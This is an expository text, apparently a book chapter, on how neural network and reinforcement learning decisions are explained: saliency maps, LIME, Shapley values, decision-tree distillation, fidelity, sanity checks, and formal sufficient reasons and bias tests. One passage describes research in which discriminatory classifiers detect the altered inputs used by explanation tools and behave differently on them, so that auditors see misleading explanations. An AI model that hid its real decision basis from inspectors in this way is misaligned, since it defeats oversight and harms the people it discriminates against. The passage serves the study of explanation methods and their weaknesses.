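People can easily read too much into a saliency map of a network that plays a game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. A saliency map can be bright around a tunnel, which seems to support the popular claim that trained agents learn to aim at tunnels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested this claim by mirroring the bricks. If the agent had learned to look for tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not, even when the ball and paddle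 were mirrored too.

Atrey and colleagues also found 11 papers that cited saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game.

### LIME

Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single decision by fitting a simple formula to the network's behaviour in similar cases:

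1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that reflects how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few inputs.
5. Report the inputs with the largest coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ *w*(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the network, the sum runs over the copies *x*′, *w*(*x*′) is a copy's weight, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs *g* uses.

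In the therapy example, suppose the original message has a weight of 1, a copy with one change has a weight of ½, and a copy with two changes has a weight of ¼. Without the penalty, the best fit has coefficients of 0.47 for naming a place and 0.37 for the late hour. If all four versions have the same weight, the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.30. If the weights fall off very steeply, the coefficients approach 0.60 and 0.50. The coefficients therefore depend on how the user chooses to define a similar case.

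A linear model also can't represent how the two inputs reinforce each other. With the weights of 1, ½ and ¼, it gives a risk of −0.08 when neither is present. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME has to sample its copies, which makes the explanation uncertain.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and they divide the network's output. If *N* is the set of all *n* inputs and *v*(*C*) is the output when only the inputs in *C* are known, the Shapley value of input *i* is

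φᵢ = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*)]

where the sum runs over every set *C* of inputs that doesn't include *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the output when *C* is already known. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *C* come before *i*.

In the therapy example, if an unknown input counts as "no", naming a place raises the estimate by 0.2 when it comes first and by 0.6 when it comes after the late hour. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The late hour adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Together the two values account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Networks with many inputs have too many sets to check, so people estimate the values with programs such as SHAP.

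A network can't normally run with an input missing, so the method has to fill the gap. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) bases its definition on states that match the known inputs and that the policy would actually visit, because other fillings can create unrealistic states. But realistic fillings can give credit to an input that the network ignores.

Suppose a network uses only the hour to estimate risk, giving 0.6 at night and 0.2 by day. Half of all messages arrive at night, and patients' phones always dim their screens at night and never by day. For a message sent at night, learning either the hour or that the screen is dim raises the expected estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, so each input gets a Shapley value of 0.1. If the method filled in the hour at random, the hour would get 0.2 and the screen 0, but the method would have to run the network on impossible cases, such as a dim screen at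 noon.

The same problem could arise with a patient's sex and medical history, where it matters much more which of the two the network uses. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the difficulties for explanation methods in engineering.

### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual input is a changed version of the case that leads to a different decision. For example, the assistant would not have called for help if the patient had not named a place, or if he had written in the afternoon. Unlike LIME's coefficients, these statements are exactly true of the network, and anyone can check them by running it on both versions. They may not be true of the world, because the patient might have written something else in the afternoon.

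Changing one input at a time can also miss causes. Suppose another network estimates a risk of 0.8 if the patient names a place or writes a farewell note, or both, and 0.1 otherwise. If he does both, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Their Shapley values are 0.35 each, which seems closer to the truth. Neither method shows which inputs were enough to determine the decision regardless of the others. Showing that requires a proof.

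With images, it also matters what the designers change. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A **distortion** changes the pixels but nothing in the game. Saliency methods that blur part of the image do this.
- A **semantics-preserving** change alters the game but keeps the concept of interest, as when they mirrored the bricks.
- A **fat-hand** change alters more than the tester intended. For example, moving the player to a new position may also change its distance from every enemy.

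Distorting the input can produce images unlike any in the game, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally plays.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is *distillation*, which means training a simpler model to imitate the whole policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

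1. Let the neural policy play, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Sample from these records, favouring states where more is at stake.
3. Train a tree on the sample.
4. Let the tree play, and record the states it visits together with the action the neural policy would have taken in each.
5. Add the new records to the old ones and repeat from step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

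Step 4 is necessary because the tree's mistakes can lead it into states that the neural policy never visits. In step 2, the stake in a state *s* is *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *V*(*s*) is the neural policy's expected total reward from *s* onwards and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its expected total reward if it takes action *a* first. The stake is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst available action.

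Bastani and colleagues prove that counting how often a copy agrees with the original policy is not enough to judge how well the copy performs. Their example is like a long corridor with a prize at the right-hand end and a slightly larger one behind a side door near the left-hand end. The best policy walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with it until the door, then walks past and gets nothing. Another copy, which always walks right, gets nearly the full reward even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere.

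VIPER's tree for the game Pong had 769 nodes and achieved a perfect score, as the neural policy did. An older method that does not consider how much each decision matters needed 7,967 nodes. A tree for a simplified version of Pong had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 trial games. However, a program for checking logical formulas found that this tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, a mistake the neural policy did not make. The researchers added a node to correct the tree and then proved that it never loses.

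If the designers use the tree to choose actions, it is a faithful explanation of those actions. But as a post-hoc explanation of the network in simplified Pong, it would have been wrong about how the network plays near the edge.

A tree can also be too big to be a useful explanation. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't do a deep tree's calculations themselves, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance of size and performance. The Pong tree applies at most 16 tests before each action, so someone could patiently follow one decision but not get an overview of all 769 nodes.

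### Where the copy disagrees

*Fidelity* is usually the proportion of states in which the copy and the policy choose the same action. Suppose a tree copies the robot childminder's policy and agrees with it in 950 of 1,000 recorded states. Of the 50 disagreements, 40 occur in the 100 emergency states.

| States | Number | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All others | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
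| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Parents are most likely to ask for an explanation after an emergency, and in emergencies the tree picks the wrong action two times in five. Recording more uneventful evenings would raise overall fidelity without improving the tree. If only one state in a thousand were an emergency, fidelity would be almost 99%. If each emergency in the original sample counted ten times as much as another state, fidelity would be 78%. Designers should report fidelity separately for the situations that matter most.

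High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance either. Qian and colleagues copied a policy for LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. A decision tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% as much reward. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% as much reward as the policy. Its higher reward doesn't make it a better explanation of the policy.

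### Testing the explanation methods

#### Does the map depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't be showing what the network learned.

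Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same when the weights were random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pixels that counted for and against the label changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so someone judging the maps by eye could have missed the change.

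*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. When the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the test to a new method. The test is best treated as a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

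#### Can a dishonest designer control the explanation?

LIME and SHAP depend on altered copies of a case, which often look quite different from real cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). They built classifiers that used only race or gender to decide, for example, who was at high risk of reoffending or who was a good loan customer. They then added a detector for altered copies and made the classifier switch to an irrelevant or harmless input whenever it was given one. The explanations tended to point to that input instead of race or gender, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. A regulator who relied on these explanations might have approved a classifier that discriminated in every real case.

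The trick works only if the detector can tell altered copies from real cases. More realistic copies should make the trick harder, but they can also produce the error in the dim-screen example, where an input gets credit for something that merely accompanies it. Both errors matter to an inspector looking for discrimination. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to foil the trick. Even a network that wasn't designed to deceive may behave strangely on cases unlike those in its training data.

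#### What if two methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, the respondent either chose between conflicting explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

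One interviewee described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and against it according to another. Both methods could be right, though the interviewee saw a clear contradiction. Suppose the network's score for refusal is 0.1 for an applicant with neither a bankruptcy nor large debts, 0.7 with only a bankruptcy, 0.9 with only large debts, and 0.8 with both. For an applicant with both, removing the bankruptcy would raise the score from 0.8 to 0.9, so the bankruptcy counts against refusal. But a bankruptcy adds 0.6 to the score when there are no large debts and subtracts 0.1 when there are. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 0.25, so by that measure it counts towards refusal. People can't resolve such a conflict until they know what each method measures.

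*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more often. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since Slack and colleagues got misleading explanations from both LIME and SHAP.

### High scores without the right conditions

It is possible to find out whether a network has learned the right considerations without using any of these methods. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon on an imaginary benefit for elderly people who visit their spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

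- be of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men;
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have less than £3,000;
- live within 50 miles if the patient is staying in hospital, or further away if the patient is an outpatient.

The researchers generated artificial applicants, trained networks on them, and measured accuracy on new applicants of the same kind. They then tested the networks on applicants who met every condition except possibly one. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

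| Training data | Ordinary test | Only age and gender matter | Only distance and type of patient matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 applicants | 99% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 applicants | 99.8% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 50,000 applicants, with each ineligible one failing a single condition | About 99% | About 98.5% | About 97% |

In the first row, the networks did about as well as guessing on the two special tests. They could still score 99% on the ordinary test because ineligible applicants failed about four of the six conditions on average, so a network that ignored two conditions would rarely make a mistake. More data of the same kind helped a little, but data in which each condition sometimes decided eligibility on its own helped much more.

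The researchers found a similar gap with real rules from Dutch tort law, which determine when someone must pay for damage. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible cases. After training on 500 examples, which covered about a third of these cases, the networks were right in at least 96% of all possible cases. But they often predicted a duty to pay when the harm could not be imputed to the person. Steging and colleagues report that one type of network made this error in 87.5% of such cases. The accuracies of 91–94% that they give for the same test imply a lower but still serious error rate, roughly between half and three quarters.

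Suppose a benefits office used the first of these networks and told a woman it had refused her because she lived too far away. The network would have ignored distance, so a faithful post-hoc explanation would not mention it.

Testing a network this way requires knowing which conditions should matter. A written reason theory can supply those conditions, so it is useful even when a neural network makes the decisions. For each default rule, the designers of the therapy assistant could write pairs of messages that differ only in whether the rule's premise holds.

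### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin thinks that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones. A readable copy that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so a copy that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere. If the copy is wrong in one case out of ten, nobody knows whether a given explanation is one of the wrong ones.

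Even a copy that makes the same predictions may use different inputs. Suppose a model uses people's age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, to predict whether they will be arrested again. A copy that uses race instead might predict almost as well, and someone relying on it to explain the model might wrongly tell a man that he was rated high risk because he is Black. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too.

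Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" applies to copies, but not to every explanation. In the therapy example, the statement "If you had not named a place, the estimate would have been 0.2" is exactly true of the network, even though it could not replace the network. But such statements are incomplete, and people may mistake them for complete explanations.

Rudin's practical arguments don't depend on this claim. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if typists get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and take the seriousness of the crime into account themselves.

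### Does a readable policy perform worse?

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data, and the team gained much more by understanding the results and correcting the data. But she makes this claim mainly about data with meaningful inputs, such as age. She accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images, although she thinks designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

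A robot that acts on camera images is harder to explain. Qian and colleagues report that SILVER, a 2025 method based on Shapley values, does well on simple control problems but assumes well-defined inputs and only two possible actions. Their method, ReShap, copies policies for two Atari games and LunarLander. The table gives each copy's reward as a percentage of the neural policy's. DQN, PPO and A2C are the algorithms used to train the neural policies.

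| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | About 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| MsPacman, PPO | About 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | About 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | About 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

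(The A2C policies for the Atari games always took the same action, so copying them was trivial.)

The trees did very well in the Atari games, but they split on 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. The first split in one tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. People can follow that rule, but nobody has established what feature 13 means. In LunarLander, where the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle, every tree lost a substantial part of the reward. The logistic regression for PPO is the most encouraging result because it kept 99.1% of the reward and uses inputs that people understand.

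These percentages also depend on how good the neural policies were. A copy is unlikely to earn twice the reward of a well-trained policy, so the DQN policy for LunarLander was probably poor. The results show that a readable policy can sometimes match a particular neural policy, but not that it can match the best one. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, earned 96% as much reward as a neural policy, but it needed 9,757 nodes. User studies would have to test whether people can use even the smaller trees.

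Some designers use a neural network to identify the objects in an image and then apply a readable policy to those objects. This makes the policy's inputs meaningful, but the problem of grounding remains.

A readable policy also may not contain reasons for and against an action. A decision tree for the therapy assistant might lead from "he named a place" and "it is late at night" to "call for help". The patient would learn which tests his message met, but not whether his wish to be left alone counted against calling. The designers could tell him that only if a reason-based model made the choice.

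## Proving which inputs were enough for a decision

For the network that rates a patient's risk as high if he names a place or writes a farewell note, either input is enough to make the therapy assistant call for help. To prove this, a program has to show that the risk estimate stays at 0.5 or above whatever the other inputs are. The proof has to cover every possible message, because a sample of altered messages could miss an exception.

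### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A *sufficient reason*, in the formal sense, is a minimal set of input values that fixes a model's output whatever the other inputs are. If *f* is the model and *x* is the case, the set *S* must satisfy

*f*(*x*ₛ; *z*) = *f*(*x*) for every *z*,

where *x*ₛ holds the inputs in *S* at their actual values and *z* gives the other inputs any values at all. The set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also satisfies the condition. Researchers also use the names "PI-explanation" (for "prime implicant", a term from logic) and "abductive explanation", as *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes. The word "reason" is purely technical here and doesn't imply that the inputs count in favour of the decision.

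A *contrastive reason* is a minimal set of inputs that could change the output if they took different values and all the other inputs stayed the same.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor.

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, guarantor | Approve | {high income}, {guarantor} | {income, guarantor} |
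| High income, no guarantor | Approve | {high income} | {income} |
| Low income, guarantor | Approve | {guarantor} | {guarantor} |
| Low income, no guarantor | Refuse | {low income, no guarantor} | {income}, {guarantor} |

In every row, each sufficient reason shares at least one input with each contrastive reason. Otherwise someone could change the output without changing the inputs that supposedly guarantee it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses this connection to compute one kind of reason from the other.

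They also warn that changing a contrastive reason makes a different decision possible but does not guarantee it. If income is a contrastive reason for a refusal, a small rise in income may not be enough for approval. Their stronger *counterfactual explanation* gives new values that guarantee a different decision, and any other inputs that must stay the same. The refused applicant in the last row could learn that she is certain to be approved if she gets a guarantor, whatever happens to her income.

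### Finding a sufficient reason by deletion

A *solver* is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist. The following procedure uses one to find a sufficient reason:

1. Hold every input at its actual value.
2. Free one input, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask the solver whether the output can now change.
4. If it can, fix the input again. If it can't, leave it free.
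5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining input.

The inputs that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. One pass is enough, because freeing more inputs never makes it harder to change the output. An input that had to stay fixed early on must therefore stay fixed at the end.

For the applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the program first frees the guarantor input. The lender always approves applicants with a high income, so the solver proves that the output can't change, and the guarantor input stays free. When the program frees income as well, the solver finds an applicant with neither a high income nor a guarantor, whom the lender would refuse. The program therefore fixes income again, which leaves high income alone as the sufficient reason.

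If an applicant has both a high income and a guarantor, the result depends on which is freed first. Freeing the guarantor first gives {high income}, and freeing income first gives {guarantor}. An explanation that lists only one could mislead her into thinking she would lose the loan without it.

### What a sufficient reason omits

If all four combinations of income and guarantor are equally likely, we can also calculate the Shapley values for the applicant with a high income and no guarantor, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

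| What is known | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 |
| High income | 1 |
| No guarantor | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

High income adds 1/4 when it comes first and 1/2 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3/8. The missing guarantor subtracts 1/4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value is −1/8.

The negative number means that the missing guarantor counted against approval. The sufficient reason omits the guarantor because an applicant with a high income would be approved with or without one. A sufficient reason consists of inputs that guaranteed the decision, while the numbers measure how much each input raises or lowers the expected output as it becomes known.

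### The formal criticism of Shapley values

Joao Marques-Silva and several colleagues argue that Shapley values are misleading. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no inputs. Rescaled into interest rates, it looks like this:

| | Guarantor | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 6% | 6% |
| Low income | 4% | 12% |

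(The 4% rate might come from a public scheme for people on low incomes.)

An applicant with a high income and a guarantor pays 6%, while the average rate is 7%. High income is the only sufficient reason for her rate, and losing her guarantor would not change it. But her Shapley values are 0 for income and −1 for the guarantor. Learning her income first lowers the expected rate from 7% to 6%, but learning it after the guarantor raises the expected rate from 5% to 6%, so the two changes average to 0.

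The researchers call an input *irrelevant* if it appears in no sufficient reason for the decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can score higher than relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of inputs. The first lender example has a milder form of this problem, since the missing guarantor is irrelevant but scores −1/8. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) already counts that as a fault.

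*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the obvious reply that the scores were never meant to measure relevance in this sense, because it could find no meaning for the scores that would not mislead people. It also cites an earlier defence of Shapley values, which promised that an input with no influence on the prediction would get a score of 0.

The reply seems right about what the numbers mean. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant expects her to pay 7%, and would correctly lower that estimate to 5% after learning only that she has a guarantor. The promise also holds if "no influence" means no influence on anyone's rate, since the guarantor matters for people on low incomes. But the applicant wants to know what affected *her* rate, and she would conclude that her guarantor saved her a percentage point. The criticism is therefore fair to how people use the scores, even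 if the scores correctly measure something else.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the fault to the function that gives each set of inputs its value, not to Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement based on sufficiency. In its simplest version, a set of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. Income then scores 1 and the guarantor 0 in both lender examples. But the correction also removes the −1/8, so the first applicant would no longer learn that the missing guarantor counts against her. That would matter if she expected to lose her job. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how facts in a database contribute to the answer to a query, suggests other replacements also derived from Shapley values.

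There is less evidence about how often the problem occurs in practice. Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, compared rankings of 18 inputs used by a model that detects attacks on computer networks. The average rank correlation with their formal explanations was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means perfect agreement. These low correlations don't show that SHAP and LIME were wrong, because the formal ranking has only two levels. Every input in the explanation ties for first and every other input ties for second, so a finer ranking can't match it exactly. A different sufficient reason for the same decision might also have matched better.

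### Testing a decision for bias

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use sufficient reasons to detect bias. They call a decision biased if it could change when only *protected* inputs change, meaning inputs such as sex that should play no part in it. They prove two results:

- A decision is biased if and only if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected input.
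- A classifier is biased, meaning that it makes at least one biased decision, if and only if some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected input.

One example is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed an entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected attributes.

| Applicant | Sufficient reasons for admission | Is the decision biased? |
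|---|---|---|
| Bob: good grades, failed the exam, male, rich hometown | {good grades, male}, {good grades, rich hometown} | Yes |
| Lisa: good grades, passed the exam, female, rich hometown | {good grades, passed exam}, {good grades, rich hometown} | No |

Bob would still get in if only his sex or only his hometown were different, but changing both would keep him out. An inspector who changed one input at a time would therefore miss the bias. Lisa's good grades and exam result guarantee her place whatever her protected characteristics are. But her second sufficient reason shows that the program is biased, because it must decide differently for some other pair of applicants who differ only in hometown.

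The first result is easy to prove. If a sufficient reason contains no protected inputs, it guarantees the decision however those inputs change. Conversely, if changing the protected inputs can't alter the decision, the unprotected inputs together guarantee it, so some minimal subset of them is a sufficient reason.

An inspector checking only the decision about Bob can hold his grades and exam result fixed and use a solver once to test whether the output can change. She doesn't need to list the sufficient reasons. They are more useful in cases like Lisa's, where the decision is fair but the reasons for it show that the program is unfair.

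A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes. Darwiche and Hirth therefore combine them into one formula, the *complete reason*. For Bob, it is "good grades, and either male or from a rich hometown". Given a suitable logical circuit for the classifier, their algorithm can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size. The formula also supports "even if" statements. In another example, Susan would get in even if her grades were poor, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

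The test depends on the list of protected inputs. If a lender's model uses postcodes that closely track race, and nobody has listed postcode as protected, the test will find no bias.

### Extracting reasons from a moral judgment

The same logic works when the model is a written moral principle. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* applies it to HERA, a program that judges whether actions are permissible. HERA represents a situation by the available actions, what each would cause, and which outcomes are good or bad. It then checks whether a formula for a chosen principle is true.

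In the main example, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would divert it towards a second person. The do-no-harm principle permits an action if it causes nothing bad. HERA classifies pulling the lever as impermissible under this principle. The sufficient reason is that the second person's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two facts is also a *necessary reason*, because the classification would be different without it.

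Refraining is permissible, and here HERA finds two sufficient reasons:

- Refraining causes neither the first person's death nor the second person's survival.
- Refraining does not cause the first person's death, and the second person's survival is not bad.

Both are correct, but it would be odd to mention that someone's survival is not bad. Lindner and Möllney therefore look for a necessary reason that is part of a sufficient reason, an idea they adapt from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. This leaves "refraining does not cause the death of person 1".

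The shortcut fails when either of two facts is enough. If pulling the lever would kill two people, each death is sufficient to make pulling it impermissible, so neither is necessary. HERA then has to use one of the longer explanations.

We could also apply the method to the therapy assistant's default rules. When Harm outranks Privacy but not Wish, the rules require a report if harm is foreseeable and the patient has not asked the assistant to stay out of it. Those two facts are the sufficient reason for the report. This sufficient reason omits the patient's privacy, which is a defeated reason, but includes the absence of a request, which an explanation based on the derivation could easily leave out. The patient needs both explanations because he may want to argue that privacy should have prevailed or that he did make a request.

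### Cost

How hard it is to find a reason depends on the model and on what people want to know. For a decision tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason that would no longer be sufficient if any input were removed. But a shorter reason that uses different inputs may exist, and finding the shortest can be much harder. The table combines results from Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), *Unifying Formal Explanations*, and from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026).

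| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Find the smallest set that fixes the output with a given probability | NP-hard | NPᴾᴾ-hard |

*Polynomial time* means that the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. Every known algorithm for an NP-hard problem can take exponential time in the worst case. Problems in the other two classes appear harder still, because no one knows how to solve them efficiently even with a machine that solves NP problems instantly.

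These are worst cases, and solvers often do better, but explanations can also be slow to compute in practice. HERA took several minutes on a desktop computer to explain a judgment about the trolley problem under the doctrine of double effect, a more complex principle. Its algorithm lists every sufficient reason before choosing one.

### Shorter reasons that usually hold

Sufficient reasons can also be too long to use. Koriche and colleagues imagine a loan decision where six conditions are needed to guarantee approval. Two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income, might be enough for 98% of applicants. They argue that the shorter explanation is better because people can rarely process more than four or five interacting facts at once.

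The 2% error depends on which applicants the calculation includes and how likely each is. If the exceptions were all recent immigrants, say, a recent immigrant who relied on the explanation could be badly misled. The lender should report which groups the exceptions come from.

Probabilities also complicate the search. For the applicant with a high income and no guarantor, fixing neither input gives a 75% chance of the same decision, but fixing only the missing guarantor gives 50%. Fixing more inputs can therefore make the decision less certain, which can't happen when the output must stay the same in every case. A program that frees one input at a time may stop at a set that is larger than necessary, because reaching a smaller one would require freeing two inputs together.

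Bassan and colleagues show that this problem does not arise when the explanation covers the model's general behaviour. Averaged over all four applicants, the chance of the same decision is 62.5% with neither input fixed and 75% with only the guarantor fixed. They prove that fixing another input never lowers this average. If the calculation uses a fixed set of recorded cases, a program can find a minimal set of inputs in polynomial time, even for a neural network. This would help an inspector learn which inputs a lender generally relies on, but a refused applicant wants an explanation of her own case, which remains hard to find.

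In their main proposal, Koriche and colleagues restore the considerations against a decision. They explain an output with a weighted sum of a few inputs, and the sum must equal the model's output in that case. LIME doesn't guarantee this match. In Koriche and colleagues' example, an applicant's 8% interest rate is the sum of −3 percentage points for low debt and +11 for a short credit history.

The method fits the sum to sampled cases, favouring those that resemble the applicant's. If the sum uses *k* inputs, the explanation's error is at most (1 + *e*^(−σ))^*k* times the error of the fit. A higher σ keeps the sample closer to the applicant's case. With two inputs, the factor is 4 when σ is 0 and about 1.3 when σ is 2.

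The individual numbers can be misleading because the sum has no constant term, so the whole 8% has to come from the two inputs. For someone with high debt and a long credit history, the same weights give +3 and −11, or an interest rate of −8%. The formula may describe cases that resemble the applicant's, but she shouldn't conclude that a longer credit history would lower her rate by 22 percentage points.

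### Cases that never occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones. The reason can therefore include unnecessary conditions, such as one that only excludes a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of credit history. Designers can tell the solver to ignore such cases. HERA, for example, has a filter that removes situations in which the same outcome is both good and bad.

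But excluding impossible cases can make an input count as a sufficient reason even though the model doesn't use it. In the earlier example, the network uses only the hour, and the phones dim their screens at night and never by day. If the solver checks all combinations of inputs, the only sufficient reason for a high estimate is the late hour. If it excludes impossible combinations, the dim screen is also a sufficient reason, because it guarantees that the hour is late.

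Excluding impossible cases could defeat the test for bias. Suppose a model uses only sex, and some entry in the medical history occurs for all women and no men. With impossible cases excluded, that entry is a sufficient reason that contains no protected input, so a decision based entirely on sex would pass the test. Inspectors should therefore include impossible cases when they test for bias, but exclude them when they advise people what to change.

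### When no part of the input is enough

If every case has the same list of inputs, at least one sufficient reason always exists, because the values of all the inputs together guarantee the output. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail for text, molecules and other inputs of varying size, where an explanation is a part of the input. For example, the entire review "great" is not enough to guarantee a positive label, because "not great" contains the same word and is negative.

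Researchers have proved that sufficient explanations exist for every case if and only if no case can be selected as a part of another case with a different label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined break this condition. In one dataset, 14% of the molecules are contained in a molecule with a different label. No classifier that reproduces the labels in any of these nine datasets can have a sufficient explanation for every decision, whatever method people use to find one.

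Allowing exceptions doesn't always solve the problem, because in some cases no part of the input can determine the label with reliability above a certain limit, which is less than 100%. Another common test removes the rest of the input and checks that the label stays the same. At least one explanation always passes this test, because the entire input does, but Weinbauer and colleagues find tasks where the result reveals nothing about the classifier.

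The therapy assistant could easily face this difficulty. "I am going to the park to hurt myself" is alarming, but the same sentence could appear in a longer message that introduces it as a song lyric. No passage from the first message is therefore enough for the decision to call for help, which also depends on nothing else in the message undercutting the threat. The explanation has to be able to mention that something is absent, as the lender's can when it lists "no guarantor".

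### Why a proved reason can be a bad one

A proof that certain inputs were sufficient doesn't show that the model used them. Suppose the lender's program checks income first and looks for a guarantor only if income is low. For an applicant with a high income and a guarantor, {guarantor} is a sufficient reason, although the program never read that part of her form. The proof depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, so it would also hold for a program that checks the guarantor first. Finding out what produced the decision requires looking at how the program runs.

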